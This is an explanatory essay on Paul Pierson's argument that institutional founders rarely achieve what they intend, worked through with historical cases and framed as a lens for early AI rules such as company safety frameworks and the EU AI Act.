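# Why founders of institutions rarely get what they intended, and what this predicts for early AI rules

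## What does the argument about founders and their institutions say?

A well-known argument in political science holds that the people who found political institutions, such as constitutions, legislatures and regulators, often do not get what they wanted from them. The politicians who drew up Canada's federal constitution in the 1860s, for example, wanted a strong central government, partly because they had just watched decentralisation contribute to a civil war in the United States. They left the provinces a number of tasks that looked trivial at the time. Those tasks became large ones when governments later took on social policy and the management of the economy, and Canada became a far less centralised federation than the United States, as the American political scientist Paul Pierson noted in *The Path to European Integration* (1994).

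An institution is a lasting set of formal rules, or a body created by such rules, that shapes what people and organisations may do. The economist Douglass North's widely used definition, "the rules of the game in a society", also covers custom, but the argument about founders concerns rules that somebody deliberately wrote. A founder is anyone with a decisive say in the first version, such as a legislator, a negotiator or a company's board. A founder's time horizon is how far into the future consequences still matter to them.

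An unanticipated consequence is an effect that the founders did not foresee. A by-product is a long-run effect of a choice that founders made for other, usually short-run, reasons, whether or not they foresaw it. Pierson's example of a by-product is the committee system of the US Congress. Henry Clay, Speaker of the House of Representatives in the early nineteenth century, introduced it with his supporters to further their immediate political goals. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle wrote that its lasting effects "could hardly have been anticipated, much less desired, by Clay".

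### Reading an origin off an effect

A functional explanation accounts for an institution's existence by the useful effects it now has. Political scientists have explained congressional committees this way, as a means for legislators with different priorities to trade support or as a means of gathering scarce information. These accounts may describe today's Congress well, but they are not evidence of what Clay wanted.

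The best-known case against this habit is Pierson's *The Limits of Design*, a 2000 article that a Polish journal republished in 2011 as *Ograniczenia planowania*. Pierson complained that political scientists had studied what institutions do much more than where they come from, and had relied on accounts "in which the effects of institutions explain the presence of those institutions". Many of these accounts drew on the economist Oliver Williamson, who explained how organisations are structured by how rational people try to cut transaction costs, the costs of making and policing agreements. Scholars of international relations had applied the same reasoning to treaties and international bodies.

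Analysts can nearly always find a function for an institution, which is a problem for this kind of explanation. Pierson's 1994 essay discusses the social protocol to the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. It was puzzling that the poorer member states signed the protocol, and the political scientist Peter Lange explained this by side payments, meaning that they got something else in return. Pierson wrote that this might well be right, but that Lange had offered no evidence for it. If analysts can add a hidden payment whenever the facts don't fit, they can make any institution look like what its members wanted.

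An effect that an institution has today can explain the institution in two ways. The founders may have intended the effect and achieved it. Or they may have intended something else, or nothing much, and later trial and error kept what worked.

### The premises

Pierson's argument goes after both of these routes. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Founders may choose a form because it seems proper or fashionable, and not because they expect it to work.
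2. Founders who do care about results may look only a short way ahead.
3. Founders who look far ahead may still be wrong about the effects.
4. Later learning and competition may fail to repair the result.

What an institution does today is therefore not, by itself, evidence of what its founders intended. Any one of the first three premises is enough to break the link between a founder's purpose and a long-run effect. Rejecting the functional explanation also requires the fourth premise, because a badly designed institution will end up looking well designed if people steadily improve it.

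The evidence for copying comes from sociology. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures as myth and ceremony, to show outsiders that they are proper organisations. The same forms therefore appear in very different settings, which sociologists call institutional isomorphism. In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell attributed it to pressure from bodies on which an organisation depends, imitation by people unsure what to do, and shared professional training. A form that founders borrow for its respectability may work badly where they adopt it. Pierson admits that sociologists disagree about how much of institution-building this explains, but he thinks the evidence is strong enough that nobody should simply assume founders are guided by results.

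A founder who copies a respectable form to gain money and allies is pursuing a different result from the one named in the charter. *Complexity in Institutional Reform* (Faguet, 2025) bases a theory on the difference between a reform's stated goals, which give it legitimacy, and the private goals of the politicians behind it, which are typically short-term and political. Pakistan's military ruler Pervez Musharraf decentralised the state, but he shut existing parties out of local elections and left responsibilities so tangled that Pakistanis never understood which level of government did what. The reform failed as local democracy, and the elected government that followed ended it in 2008. On Faguet's reading, Musharraf wanted public jobs that would yield loyal votes and did not want local leaders who might become rivals, so the design served him fairly well while he was in power. An institution's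 failure to achieve its declared purpose therefore doesn't show that the founder miscalculated, unless we also know that the founder wanted to achieve that purpose.

Politicians in democracies have short horizons because voters judge them soon. A politician who faces re-election in two years has little reason to weigh effects that will arrive in ten. Pierson distinguishes this from the case of someone who cares about the distant future but sees no way to influence it, and so also acts on the near term. He takes seriously three devices that lengthen horizons. Politicians may answer to supporters who think long-term, they may make a credible commitment (a promise others can trust because breaking it would harm the politician or has become impossible), or they may belong to a party whose younger members will inherit its reputation and can withhold support from leaders who damage it. All three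 depend on someone being able to see who did what and punish them for it, which is feasible with budgets and interest rates but much harder elsewhere in politics. They also tend to be weakest when founders are writing new rules, because the settled organisations that would hold those founders to account often don't exist yet.

Even far-sighted founders struggle to predict the effects of their choices. One reason is that organisations interact. Ten organisations have 45 possible pairings and twenty have 190, so each new one adds more interactions than the last, and a measure meant for one field affects others. Decision-makers are also short of time and have to delegate. In addition, people overrate recent and vivid events, pay too little attention to sample size, and assume that big events must have big causes. Pierson therefore makes a testable prediction that founders will focus too much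 on the last dramatic failure. Canada's founders, who had the recent example of the American Civil War, fit this prediction. Faguet, by contrast, treats unforeseen effects as random. If people err in the same direction, their mistakes will not average out, and in any case a single mistake in building an institution can be very large.

Economists answer that the founders' wisdom hardly matters, because badly organised firms lose to better ones and managers learn. As Williamson wrote, "Once the unanticipated consequences are understood, these effects will thereafter be anticipated". Pierson doubts that this carries over to politics. An electoral law usually has no rival in its own territory to lose to, as a shop might lose customers to the shop next door. Competition between states, or between parties under the same law, doesn't pit one electoral law against another. Learning is slow because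 politics has nothing like a price to show how well an arrangement is working, since the people involved want different things and an effect may appear long after its cause. People also tend to filter out what contradicts their picture of how politics works. Even when they learn, they have to get the change past the rules and interests that protect the existing arrangement.

### The two-phase diagram

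Pierson closed the article with a diagram that turns the premises into yes-or-no questions. The first phase covers an institution's origins, including whether the founders chose it for its expected results, whether they had long time horizons, and whether it escaped serious unintended consequences. If all three answers are yes, a functional explanation is likely to hold and the inquiry can stop.

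One "no" does not rule out the functional explanation, but the explanation then needs some mechanism of repair. The second phase, evolution, therefore asks whether the environment encourages competition or learning, whether people can revise the institution easily, and whether its development is path-dependent. Revision is easy when there are few veto points, the stages at which some person or body can block a change of rules. Path dependence means that early steps make it increasingly hard to switch to an alternative that was once available. If there is real pressure to improve, revision is easy and there is little path dependence, a functional explanation becomes plausible again, whatever the founders intended. Otherwise it is improbable. In the first phase, Clay's committees fail the question about horizons, while Canada's constitution passes that question but fails the next one.

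The diagram has no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate its logic. Suppose that each of the three conditions at the founding holds in four cases out of five, independently of the others. All three then hold in about half of all cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Suppose also that later repair succeeds in a quarter of the remaining cases. The functional explanation is then right about 63 per cent of the time. For more than a third of institutions, present effects are a poor guide to origin, even with fairly capable founders. If the conditions tend to occur together, as they may in stable and well-run countries, the explanation is right more often.

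In "The Limits of Institutional Design", chapter 4 of *Politics in Time* (2004), Pierson gave further reasons to doubt that an institution's effects are the ones its founders intended. Any institution has several effects, so an analyst who assumes that a useful one explains why the institution was created may be wrong. Circumstances also change while the rules stay the same. Founders leave, and people with other preferences inherit the institution.

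Pierson had already made the points about surroundings and successors in his 1994 essay. He wrote that new governments in the European Community sometimes used dormant powers in ways nobody had expected, but more often could not carry out their own policies because of "the dead weight of past initiatives". Neither point depends on the founder having been careless. A rule can suit its circumstances exactly for ten years and then stop suiting them. Canada is arguably an example of this as much as of error, since predicting the welfare state in the 1860s would have taken remarkable foresight.

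### Ancestry and limits

Much of this argument predates Pierson. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action and listed five causes. People act in ignorance. They make errors, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other results, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act regardless of the consequences. And a public prediction may change the behaviour it was about. Short horizons in Pierson's sense resemble the immediacy of interest, but Merton was describing intense desire and Pierson mostly an incentive, which leads even a calm politician with an election coming to behave in the same way.

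Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen effects must be bad. The economist Friedrich Hayek took this idea much further. He described language, markets and much of the law as results of human action but not of human design, a phrase he took from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson. He believed that such orders could draw on more knowledge than any designer has. Pierson cites Hayek among the writers who saw unintended effects in all social action. Pierson himself writes about formal political rules, a narrower subject, and is much less confident than Hayek that time will improve them.

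Pierson treats the length of time horizons and the strength of learning and competition as variables, and he wants researchers to find out what raises and lowers them. Foresight also varies, because some settings are more tightly connected than others. He does not claim that founders are always short-sighted or mistaken. He points out that governments do not usually confiscate property for a quick gain in revenue, and that lobby groups avoid lying to legislators because they will need their good reputation again. He thinks conditions that favour a functional explanation are fairly common, and he recommends treating function as a hypothesis and testing it against other explanations of the same institution.

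Taken alone, the article supports only the modest conclusion that we should not assume founders got what they wanted. Pierson illustrates the stronger claim, that they rarely do, with examples but does not count cases. He says that political scientists had done very little systematic work comparing how institutions arise and change. His contrast between politics and markets is also open to question. The sociologist Bob Jessop, in his introduction to the Polish translation, thought that Pierson gave economics too much credit, because real markets do not behave quite as the textbooks describe. If Jessop is right, rules that companies write for themselves may be nearly as prone to these failures as legislation.

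Both sorts of rule exist for AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different dangerous capabilities call for. Anthropic's, first issued in 2023, is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of these companies also adopted unusual structures, such as the non-profit board that OpenAI placed over its commercial business. Governments have passed laws, among them the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's 2025 statute on frontier models. Both laws use a compute threshold, a number of training calculations (FLOP) above which duties apply. The founders of these arrangements stated their aims in public, often at length, so readers can compare those aims with what followed.

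## Do founders act on short-term interests?

A founder can announce a distant aim and still choose rules for their effects over the next year or two. Pierson distinguishes founders who do this because they don't care about later years from those who care but feel powerless to affect them. Both kinds may make the same choices, but different things would change their minds.

### The arithmetic of staying in power

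Suppose a founder must choose between two designs. Design A brings 10 units of benefit now and loses 2 units in every later year. Design B brings nothing now and gains 1 unit in every later year. The founder values a benefit next year at 95 per cent of the same benefit today, has a 75 per cent chance each year of staying in power, and ignores anything that happens after losing power.

A benefit one year ahead then counts for 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125 of its full value, a benefit two years ahead for 0.7125², and so on. All later years together have a weight of 0.7125 ÷ (1 − 0.7125), or about 2.5. Design A is worth 10 minus twice that weight, or about 5.0, and design B is worth about 2.5. The founder picks A, although it does damage in every later year.

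| Yearly chance of staying in power | Weight of all later years | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 81% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 9.3 | −8.5 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 19 | −28 | 19 |

A founder prefers A if the chance of staying is below about 81 per cent. A small difference in expected time in office can therefore change the choice, since a founder at 75 per cent can expect three more years and a founder at 81 per cent a little over four. Impatience alone would have to be extreme to have the same effect. A founder who was certain of staying would prefer A only if a benefit lost more than 23 per cent of its value with each year's delay. Even founders who plan sensibly for their own old age may therefore write short-sighted rules, because they may not stay in office long enough to benefit from better ones.

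The payoffs are invented, and different ones would move the switching point. Real risk is also less evenly spread over time. An elected founder is fairly safe until polling day and may then lose office, so effects that arrive just before the vote matter much more to the founder than effects that arrive just after it.

A powerless founder cares about every future year no matter who governs, but expects a successor to repeal either design on taking office. The losses from A and the gains from B both stop when the founder loses power, so the values are again 5.0 and 2.5. Both kinds of founder therefore choose A, and nobody could tell them apart by that choice. They would respond differently to an offer to make B impossible to repeal. The powerless founder would then value B at 19 and give up as much as 14 units today to secure it. The indifferent founder would still value B at 2.5 and give up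 nothing.

### Stockman, pensions and the voters

Elections are the usual reason democratic leaders focus on the short term, but dictators can do so too. When Musharraf decentralised Pakistan, the Supreme Court had allowed him only three years in power, and Faguet attributes the reform to Musharraf's need to stay longer.

Pierson illustrates the electoral mechanism with David Stockman, US President Ronald Reagan's budget director. In 1981 Stockman refused to spend much political capital on the long-run shortfall in Social Security, the federal pension scheme, which he called "some other guy's problem in 2010". He made the remark to the journalist William Greider, whose article appeared in *The Atlantic* that December. The economist David Henderson gives the English wording and some of the background on Econlib.

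The background complicates the case. Jake Pickle, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted to raise the normal retirement age from 65 to 68, phased in between 1990 and 2000. Stockman wanted savings almost at once, and in May 1981 he proposed a deep cut in benefits for people who retired early, at 62. The Senate voted 96 to 0 against cutting early retirees' benefits so abruptly. According to a Brookings account, Reagan "got exactly nowhere" in persuading the public that the scheme was going broke.

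The person taking the short-term view was an appointed official who needed the budget to improve within a few years, while several elected politicians supported the slower plan. Fear of voters can explain both positions. Pickle's plan imposed losses on people who were still a decade or more from retirement and were unlikely to vote on it in 1982. Elections make politicians avoid visible losses before the next vote, and sometimes the easiest way is to legislate losses that take effect later. In this case, the delay happened to suit the long-run health of the scheme.

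Congress passed a rescue package in 1983, and Pickle got a rise in the retirement age added to it, this time to 67 and phased in until 2027. Henderson estimated in 2012 that the original Pickle bill would have left the federal debt at least $1 trillion lower. That assumes Congress would otherwise have made the same decisions on taxes and benefits, which is doubtful. The rescue was not permanent. At a Brookings event (2026), a speaker put the programme's long-run deficit at 4.4 per cent of taxable payroll, up from 3.8 per cent. Closing it with taxes alone would mean raising the payroll tax rate from 12.4 to 16.8 per cent. Most of the increase in the deficit came from a lower forecast of the birth rate, and part of the rest came from Donald Trump's 2025 tax law, which took $169 billion in revenue from the programme.

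In TIME's *What Stockman Said*, Stockman also admits that he worked on the wider economic programme in "a 20-or 25-day time frame" and did not think the plan all the way through. A founder working this quickly may care a great deal about the future but have no time to examine it.

In a 2009 article on natural disasters in the United States, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra looked for direct evidence that voters punish foresight. They compared county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparation. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparation.

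These are strong incentives to neglect the future, and they can exist even when voters are patient. Voters can easily notice a relief payment but not a flood that a drainage scheme prevented. They also can't easily tell whether the scheme was necessary or a favour to a local builder.

Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate these explanations in a survey experiment published in 2012. They described policies to members of the public and varied when the benefits would arrive. Support fell when the benefits came later, but they found little sign that people simply preferred to have good things sooner. Much of the drop came from respondents' doubts that the policy would work as described over a long period and that later politicians would keep to it.

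Many voters resemble the powerless founder. If that is right, a politician could win support for a long-run policy by making it harder to abandon. This may not hold in an election campaign, though, because survey respondents read a description of the delayed benefit, which real voters may never hear of.

### Henry Clay and the House committees

Pierson took the example of Henry Clay's committees from Shepsle, who had developed the idea with Gerald Gamm. Gamm and Shepsle argued that Clay created more permanent committees in the House of Representatives so that he could hand out desirable seats and keep the support of ordinary members. Jeffery Jenkins later argued that Clay also did this to win support for his 1824 presidential campaign.

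In the first Congress (1789–91), the House appointed 220 temporary "select" committees, usually one for each piece of legislation. By 1827–28, permanent "standing" committees produced 90 per cent of the bills that reached the floor. Clay was Speaker for much of the intervening period, but the House already had nine standing committees when he took the chair in 1811, and his role looks smaller when the two main episodes of change are examined closely.

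Jenkins and Stewart (1999), in *Order from Chaos*, examined both episodes. In 1816 the House created six standing committees at once, the largest single expansion before the Civil War. Five were each to check the spending of a government department, and the sixth was to check spending on public buildings. The War of 1812 had left the government's finances in disorder. The Treasury had tried to borrow $80 million and netted only $34 million, unpaid suppliers were complaining to their representatives, and the War Department had not settled its accounts since 1798. Henry St. George Tucker, a first-term member from Virginia with no particular standing, moved the resolution. The surviving reports name one speaker against it and don't mention Clay as a sponsor.

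Members of the House had an immediate interest in calming suppliers and lenders, and creating new committees was a quick way to look busy. The committees soon did little. In 1819 the committee responsible for the Post Office reported that checking the mass of receipts would take many months, and it gave up. In 1840 members of an older spending committee asked the House to abolish their committee, and the House refused by 148 votes to 6. Congressman Isaac Leet asked whether his constituents would be satisfied if he told them the committee was unnecessary.

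An explanation based on Clay fits the second episode even less well. In 1822 three of the most important committees, on foreign, military and naval affairs, were still formally select committees that the House reappointed each session. Clay seems to have preferred this because he could use them to harass the administration. The House made them permanent while he was away in Kentucky.

Jenkins and Stewart think the members were trying to restore order. Parties had broken down, and the House had needed 22 ballots to elect a Speaker in 1820 and 12 in 1821. It had just spent nearly a month arguing about how many seats each state should have, and members kept quarrelling over which committee should receive a bill. A group of seven senior members then proposed a rule that gave standing committees priority over select ones. Leaving three major committees as select committees would have made little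 sense under that rule, so the House made them standing committees.

Clay was one important participant among many, and one of the decisive steps went against his apparent wishes, so this evidence fits poorly with the view of him as a short-sighted architect. It fits better with the broader idea that the modern committee system was a by-product. Nobody in 1816 or 1822 was designing that system, and several of its main supports came much later. Rules that protect a committee's bill from amendment on the floor had no formal basis until 1890, and the House did not write detailed committee responsibilities into its rules until 1946.

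The members of 1822 may still have wanted what committees now provide, an orderly way to handle legislation. If they did, that would support a functional explanation for part of the system. The evidence is thin, because no participant left a direct statement of motive, and a newspaper editor who followed Congress closely decided in March 1822 that the rule changes were not interesting enough to describe to his readers. Jenkins and Stewart call their explanations "at best, plausible conjectures". They also assume from the start that committees developed to solve problems of collective decision-making, so they were illustrating that view more than testing it.

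### Fighting over shares and reforming for quick gains

An institution's effects on society can be by-products even when its founders think long term. The political scientist Jack Knight argued in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) that people usually create institutions while fighting over who gets what, with each side seeking the rule that gives it the larger share. The side that would suffer less from a failure to agree can hold out longer, so the weaker side gives in. Whatever the rule does for society as a whole is a by-product of that struggle.

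Suppose rule X gives a strong group 4 units and a weak group 2, while rule Y gives each of them 3.5. If they fail to agree, the strong group gets 2 and the weak group gets nothing. The strong group insists on X, and the weak group accepts because 2 is better than nothing. Together they end up with one unit less than they would have had under Y. The weak group could offer the strong group some of the extra 1.5 units it would gain from Y, but this works only if the strong group believes the transfers will continue after it gives up X.

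In Knight's account, founders may look decades ahead, and a farsighted group may fight even harder because the shares they win will last longer. The 1821 contest for the House speakership was a milder example of such a fight. Philip Barbour of Virginia won with 88 of 172 votes, and his main rivals all received good committee posts, two of them as chairmen. Jenkins and Stewart infer from these appointments that there was a bargain. If they are right, committee seats became valuable partly because factions needed something to trade.

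Faguet asks why politicians with short horizons reform their countries' basic rules, as they do all over the world, when the effects are slow and uncertain. He argues that the act of reforming can benefit them immediately, whatever the new institution does later. In design A's terms, the 10 units often come from announcing or launching the reform.

In Peru, Alejandro Toledo promised regional government during the 2001 presidential campaign, mainly to set himself apart from two former presidents, and the promise helped him win. His government then rushed through regional elections in 2002 but withheld money and powers until the regions merged into larger ones. This meant newly elected governors had to campaign to abolish their own jobs. An opposition party won 12 of the 25 governorships and Toledo's party won one, and the reform then stalled.

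Venezuela's reform of criminal procedure, approved in 1998, stalled for a related reason. The code banned police from arresting suspects just to investigate them. Its backers also wanted to break two old parties' hold on the state, including the courts. They had largely done so by the time the code took effect 18 months later, and then lost interest in training police and prosecutors. Arrests fell by more than 80 per cent, but police killings rose from 100 to 200 a year to more than 1,000, as officers killed suspects they could no longer arrest.

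Faguet and Shami (2021), in *The Incoherence of Institutional Reform*, developed the basic idea by comparing decentralisation in Pakistan and Bolivia. Bolivia's leaders also had pressing troubles in the 1990s. Their party, the MNR, was in decline, and business elites in the east were demanding secession. They gave power to more than 300 elected municipalities, hoping to win loyal supporters in the countryside and expose the eastern elites as unelected. This required local elections that worked. The number of registered voters more than doubled, local governments moved investment towards schools and basic services, and by 2008 even a powerful president, Evo Morales, could not reverse the reform.

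A short-run motive produced a durable and useful institution in Bolivia and a failed one in Pakistan. To predict how an institution will turn out, one has to know whether the founder's immediate plan depended on it doing its official job, not only that the founder was thinking about the next election.

The founders in Bolivia did not benefit from the result for long, because the MNR collapsed with the rest of the old party system. Faguet finds this pattern elsewhere. His 2025 draft sorts sixteen reforms by "instrumental mismatch", the gap between a reform's declared goals and the tools politicians chose for it. All six reforms with a large gap missed their declared goals but achieved the politicians' private ones. All six with a small gap achieved their declared goals, but five turned out badly for the reformers and the sixth, in Argentina, helped them only for a time. The published 2026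 version, based on 13 case studies, reports the same pattern.

This is suggestive evidence that politicians often pursue near-term private goals, and that reforms which work tend to escape their control. But the cases are not a random sample, and the scholars who developed the theory also judged them. Part of the pattern is nearly true by definition, since tools that suit a declared goal badly are unlikely to achieve it. And where politicians kept their private goals to themselves, scholars have to infer them partly from the design, which is close to the practice Pierson criticized of inferring an institution's origin from its effects. The inference is safest in a case like Toledo's, where the campaign came first and anyone could see what he stood to gain from the promise.

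### What makes founders look further ahead

The simplest of the three devices that can lengthen a politician's horizon is having to answer to supporters who think long-term. If those supporters decide the next election, even an entirely selfish politician has an immediate reason to serve their long-term concerns. But this works only if they notice what the politician is doing, and the voters in Healy and Malhotra's study apparently did not notice, or did not value, preparation for disasters.

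Younger members of a party can also restrain a leader from acting on short-term interests. In the earlier example, a leader with a 75 per cent yearly chance of staying preferred A. A younger colleague with a 95 per cent chance of remaining in politics would value A at −8.5 and B at 9.3. If the leader needs the votes of such colleagues, they can demand B in return. David Soskice, Robert Bates and David Epstein made this argument in 1992, and pointed out that ambition to rise within an organisation also restrains people. This depends on the organisation lasting long enough for the younger members to inherit something, which was unlikely in Bolivia's MNR.

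Credible commitment addresses the difficulty a powerless founder faces. A ruler may sincerely promise to repay a loan and later find it cheaper to default. Lenders can foresee this, so they charge higher interest or refuse to lend. The ruler may therefore gain by giving up the power to default. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best choice today is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

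In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this to England. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of the Crown's debt. After the revolution of 1688–89, Parliament gained lasting control over taxation, and a king could no longer easily change the terms of a loan on his own. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent by the late 1730s. North and Weingast argued that lenders had come to believe the government's political promise to honour its debts.

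The timing raises doubts about how much the settlement did to reassure lenders. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1689, and moved with wars and other threats. David Stasavage has argued that lenders' confidence also depended on which party controlled Parliament. The case is even weaker as evidence of foresight. William III accepted limits on his power while he urgently needed money for a war with France. A credible commitment can be a by-product of a short-run bargain, so the long-run capacity to borrow that he gained doesn't show he was thinking about the 1730s.

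Pierson replies that all of these arguments work better in markets than in politics. Someone who plants slow-growing trees can profit before the harvest by selling the land next year at a price that reflects the future timber, but a politician cannot sell a share in a good constitution. The independent central bank, the usual modern example of a political commitment that works, comes from a field where broken promises are fairly easy to see.

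His other objection is that all three devices are weakest at a founding. England in 1689 is a partial exception, since Parliament was already centuries old. Fear of future rivals can also lead founders to restrict the institution they create, a motive Terry Moe called political uncertainty.

Pensions are a good test of the objection about foundings because people pay in decades before they collect. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Alan Jacobs compared how Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States created and later reformed public pensions, from Germany's 1889 law to its 2001 reform. He found that elected governments imposed early costs for later benefits only when they felt reasonably safe from defeat, expected the investment to pay off, and had the institutional capacity to overcome groups that wanted to avoid the cost. The first condition matches the chance of staying in power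 in the earlier calculation, and the other two show why a safe government may still do nothing.

When Franklin Roosevelt founded Social Security in 1935, he took nearly the opposite view to Stockman's. On learning that the draft scheme would run short of money decades later and need general taxation, he told his officials to close the gap. His labour secretary, Frances Perkins, recalled him objecting that they could not sell the country short in 1980 any more than in 1935. The revised plan would have built a reserve of about $47 billion by 1980. Roosevelt did not ignore elections, however, and the new payroll tax started in January 1937, two months after he won a second term.

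He could not protect the reserve, though. In 1939 Congress postponed a planned tax increase and made benefits more generous in the early years, which moved the scheme towards paying current pensioners from current taxes. Some of the critics had respectable reasons. They feared that the government would simply spend the reserve, and many blamed the new tax for deepening the recession of 1937–38. But the decision, made a few years after the founding, also gave people benefits sooner and costs later.

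Canada's experience was almost the reverse. It set up its national pension plan in 1965 and lent the surplus contributions to the provinces on favourable terms. For some provinces, being able to fund their current projects this way was a large part of the plan's attraction. The plan saved money for the future because the provinces wanted to borrow it immediately. Contributions were still far too low for an ageing population. In the 1990s the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise them from under 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003, and put the surplus under an investment board that operates at arm's length from ministers.

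That reform took substantial money from voters within a few years to pay for pensions decades away. Unlike Roosevelt's reserve, it was protected by a rule that major changes to the plan need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. The rule dated from the 1960s, and by the 1990s provincial governments had long experience of using it. Roosevelt looked further ahead than the Canadians of 1965, but the Canadian reformers of the 1990s had better means of protecting the money. This contrast supports Pierson's point about founding moments, though two schemes in different countries are limited evidence.

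## Why do founders misjudge long-run effects?

Roosevelt's officials could estimate how many Americans would be over 65 in 1980 because all of those people had already been born. Founders rarely have such reliable evidence. They usually have to predict how people will use a rule, how it will combine with other rules, and what governments will be doing decades later.

An unwelcome result doesn't always mean that the founders misjudged, because they sometimes foresee an effect and accept it to get something else they want. Sometimes opponents predict the effect but lose the vote, so the founders had the information and discounted it. Only an effect that neither side foresaw suggests that nobody could have known. Even a correct warning may not show foresight, because opponents of a new constitution usually predict many disasters, and one of them may come true by luck.

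### Overload, interaction and the last disaster

In the 1980s the governments of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, agreed to settle workplace health and safety rules by majority vote because they worried that national rules might be disguised trade barriers. According to Pierson, who drew on research by Volker Eichener, committees of experts did much of the work and combined the best practices of several countries into standards that were often higher than those of any member state. They also regulated how factories made things, which a common market in products did not clearly require. The poorer southern states had the most to lose, but their few specialists either joined the consensus or could not keep up. These governments could probably have understood any single regulation, but there were too many for them to follow.

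Founders can hardly avoid delegating in this way. Reich (2016), in *Incomplete Designs*, points out that a rule meant to correct one body's failings usually leaves further decisions to other people with failings of their own. For example, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations gives procedural rights to foreigners under arrest, because governments tend to neglect outsiders. In the United States, state and local governments have to carry out much of this, but they see little benefit in protecting foreigners and have repeatedly failed to do it properly.

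Rules also change one another's effects. In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nobody can work out what a measure will do in a system of connected parts by studying it alone, because the result depends on what else is in place and on how people adapt. For example, the Community's founding treaty, the Treaty of Rome of 1957, let workers move between member states, while each state went on running its own welfare system. Neither arrangement looked threatening by itself, but together they meant that a government could not generally reserve benefits for its own citizens or insist that people spend them at home. By 1994 the European Court of Justice had issued more than 300 decisions on the subject, and Pierson says that governments did not fully grasp what the rules meant until the end of the 1980s.

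Small chances of error also add up along a chain of causes. If a founder has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each step, independently of the others, the chance of being right about all of seven steps is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

Founders make a more predictable kind of mistake when they focus so heavily on the last dramatic failure that they neglect other dangers they already know about. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the federal disaster agency into it. By 2005, according to Congress's auditors, almost three in four dollars the department offered to local emergency services came from programmes focused on terrorism. That August, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and the federal response was slow and confused, even though officials knew of the danger and had rehearsed for a hurricane hitting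 the city only a year earlier. Investigators also blamed weak flood walls and poor decisions by state and city leaders, so the new department was at most part of the problem.

A founder could avoid all these errors and still be wrong, because circumstances change. A clause in the US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In the 1960s Congress and the courts relied on new readings of that clause to ban racial discrimination in private businesses such as hotels. In *Against Design*, Devins, Koppl and colleagues trace how these readings later gave legal support to the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which the authorities have used disproportionately against African Americans. They conclude that nobody can list in advance the uses a clause may acquire. If so, founders cannot assign probabilities to those uses either, a stronger claim than Pierson's. This claim fits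 broad wording better than narrow wording, since the requirement that a president be at least 35 has meant the same thing since the eighteenth century.

### The US Senate and the state legislatures

The framers of the US Constitution needed the states to ratify it, so they gave the states their own chamber, the Senate. Each state's legislature would choose two senators to speak for the state in national politics. According to Rossum, in *The Seventeenth Amendment and the Death of Federalism*, the framers relied on self-interest, expecting senators who wanted another term to protect the powers of the state whose legislature could reelect them.

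The clauses the framers wrote gave the state legislatures less control than before. Under the Articles of Confederation, the previous constitution, a state appointed its delegates to Congress for one year at a time, paid them and could recall them whenever it liked. Senators had six-year terms and federal pay, and no state could recall them. The framers also wanted a steady chamber that could resist passing moods, and close control by the states would have defeated that aim.

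Opponents of ratification saw this danger. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate, warned that senators would be independent of their states for six years at a time. At New York's ratifying convention, critics proposed letting the state legislatures recall senators, and Alexander Hamilton argued against it. Supporters therefore knew they were giving up some control over senators and thought the benefits justified it.

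At first the arrangement did roughly what its founders wanted. Clinton (2005), in *Roll Call Voting in the Congresses of Confederation and the U.S. Senate*, studied votes from 1781 to 1797. Both the old Congress and the early Senate seem to have represented the states' preferences, even though the legislatures had weaker means of controlling senators than of controlling delegates to the old Congress.

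Legislatures could not recall senators, so they tried to control them by sending instructions. By custom, a senator who would not obey resigned. The political scientist William Riker, whose 1955 study Pierson relied on, listed 15 forced resignations between 1808 and 1846. John Tyler of Virginia, a future president, resigned in 1836 rather than vote to erase the Senate's censure of President Andrew Jackson. But the custom had no legal force. One senator said in a speech reproduced by Oxford University Press that once legislatures had chosen their senators "they have no longer any control over them".

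According to *The Constitutional Life of Legislative Instructions in America*, state legislatures stopped instructing their senators partly because senators served six-year terms while the legislatures' membership changed quickly. A senator who defied an instruction could often outlast the legislators who gave it. In the 1840s and 1850s, Southern Democrats also used instructions to drive their Whig rivals out of the Senate. People came to associate the practice with the South, and it did not survive the Civil War.

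The legislatures were meanwhile losing their free choice of senators. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas campaigned across Illinois for a Senate seat that the legislature would fill, and many people voted for state legislators with that contest in mind. By the 1890s party conventions in many states were pledging their candidates for the legislature to a particular senator. Oregon went further and let candidates for the legislature promise to elect whoever won a popular vote for the Senate. A Democrat, George Chamberlain, won that vote, and the Republican legislature elected him in 1909.

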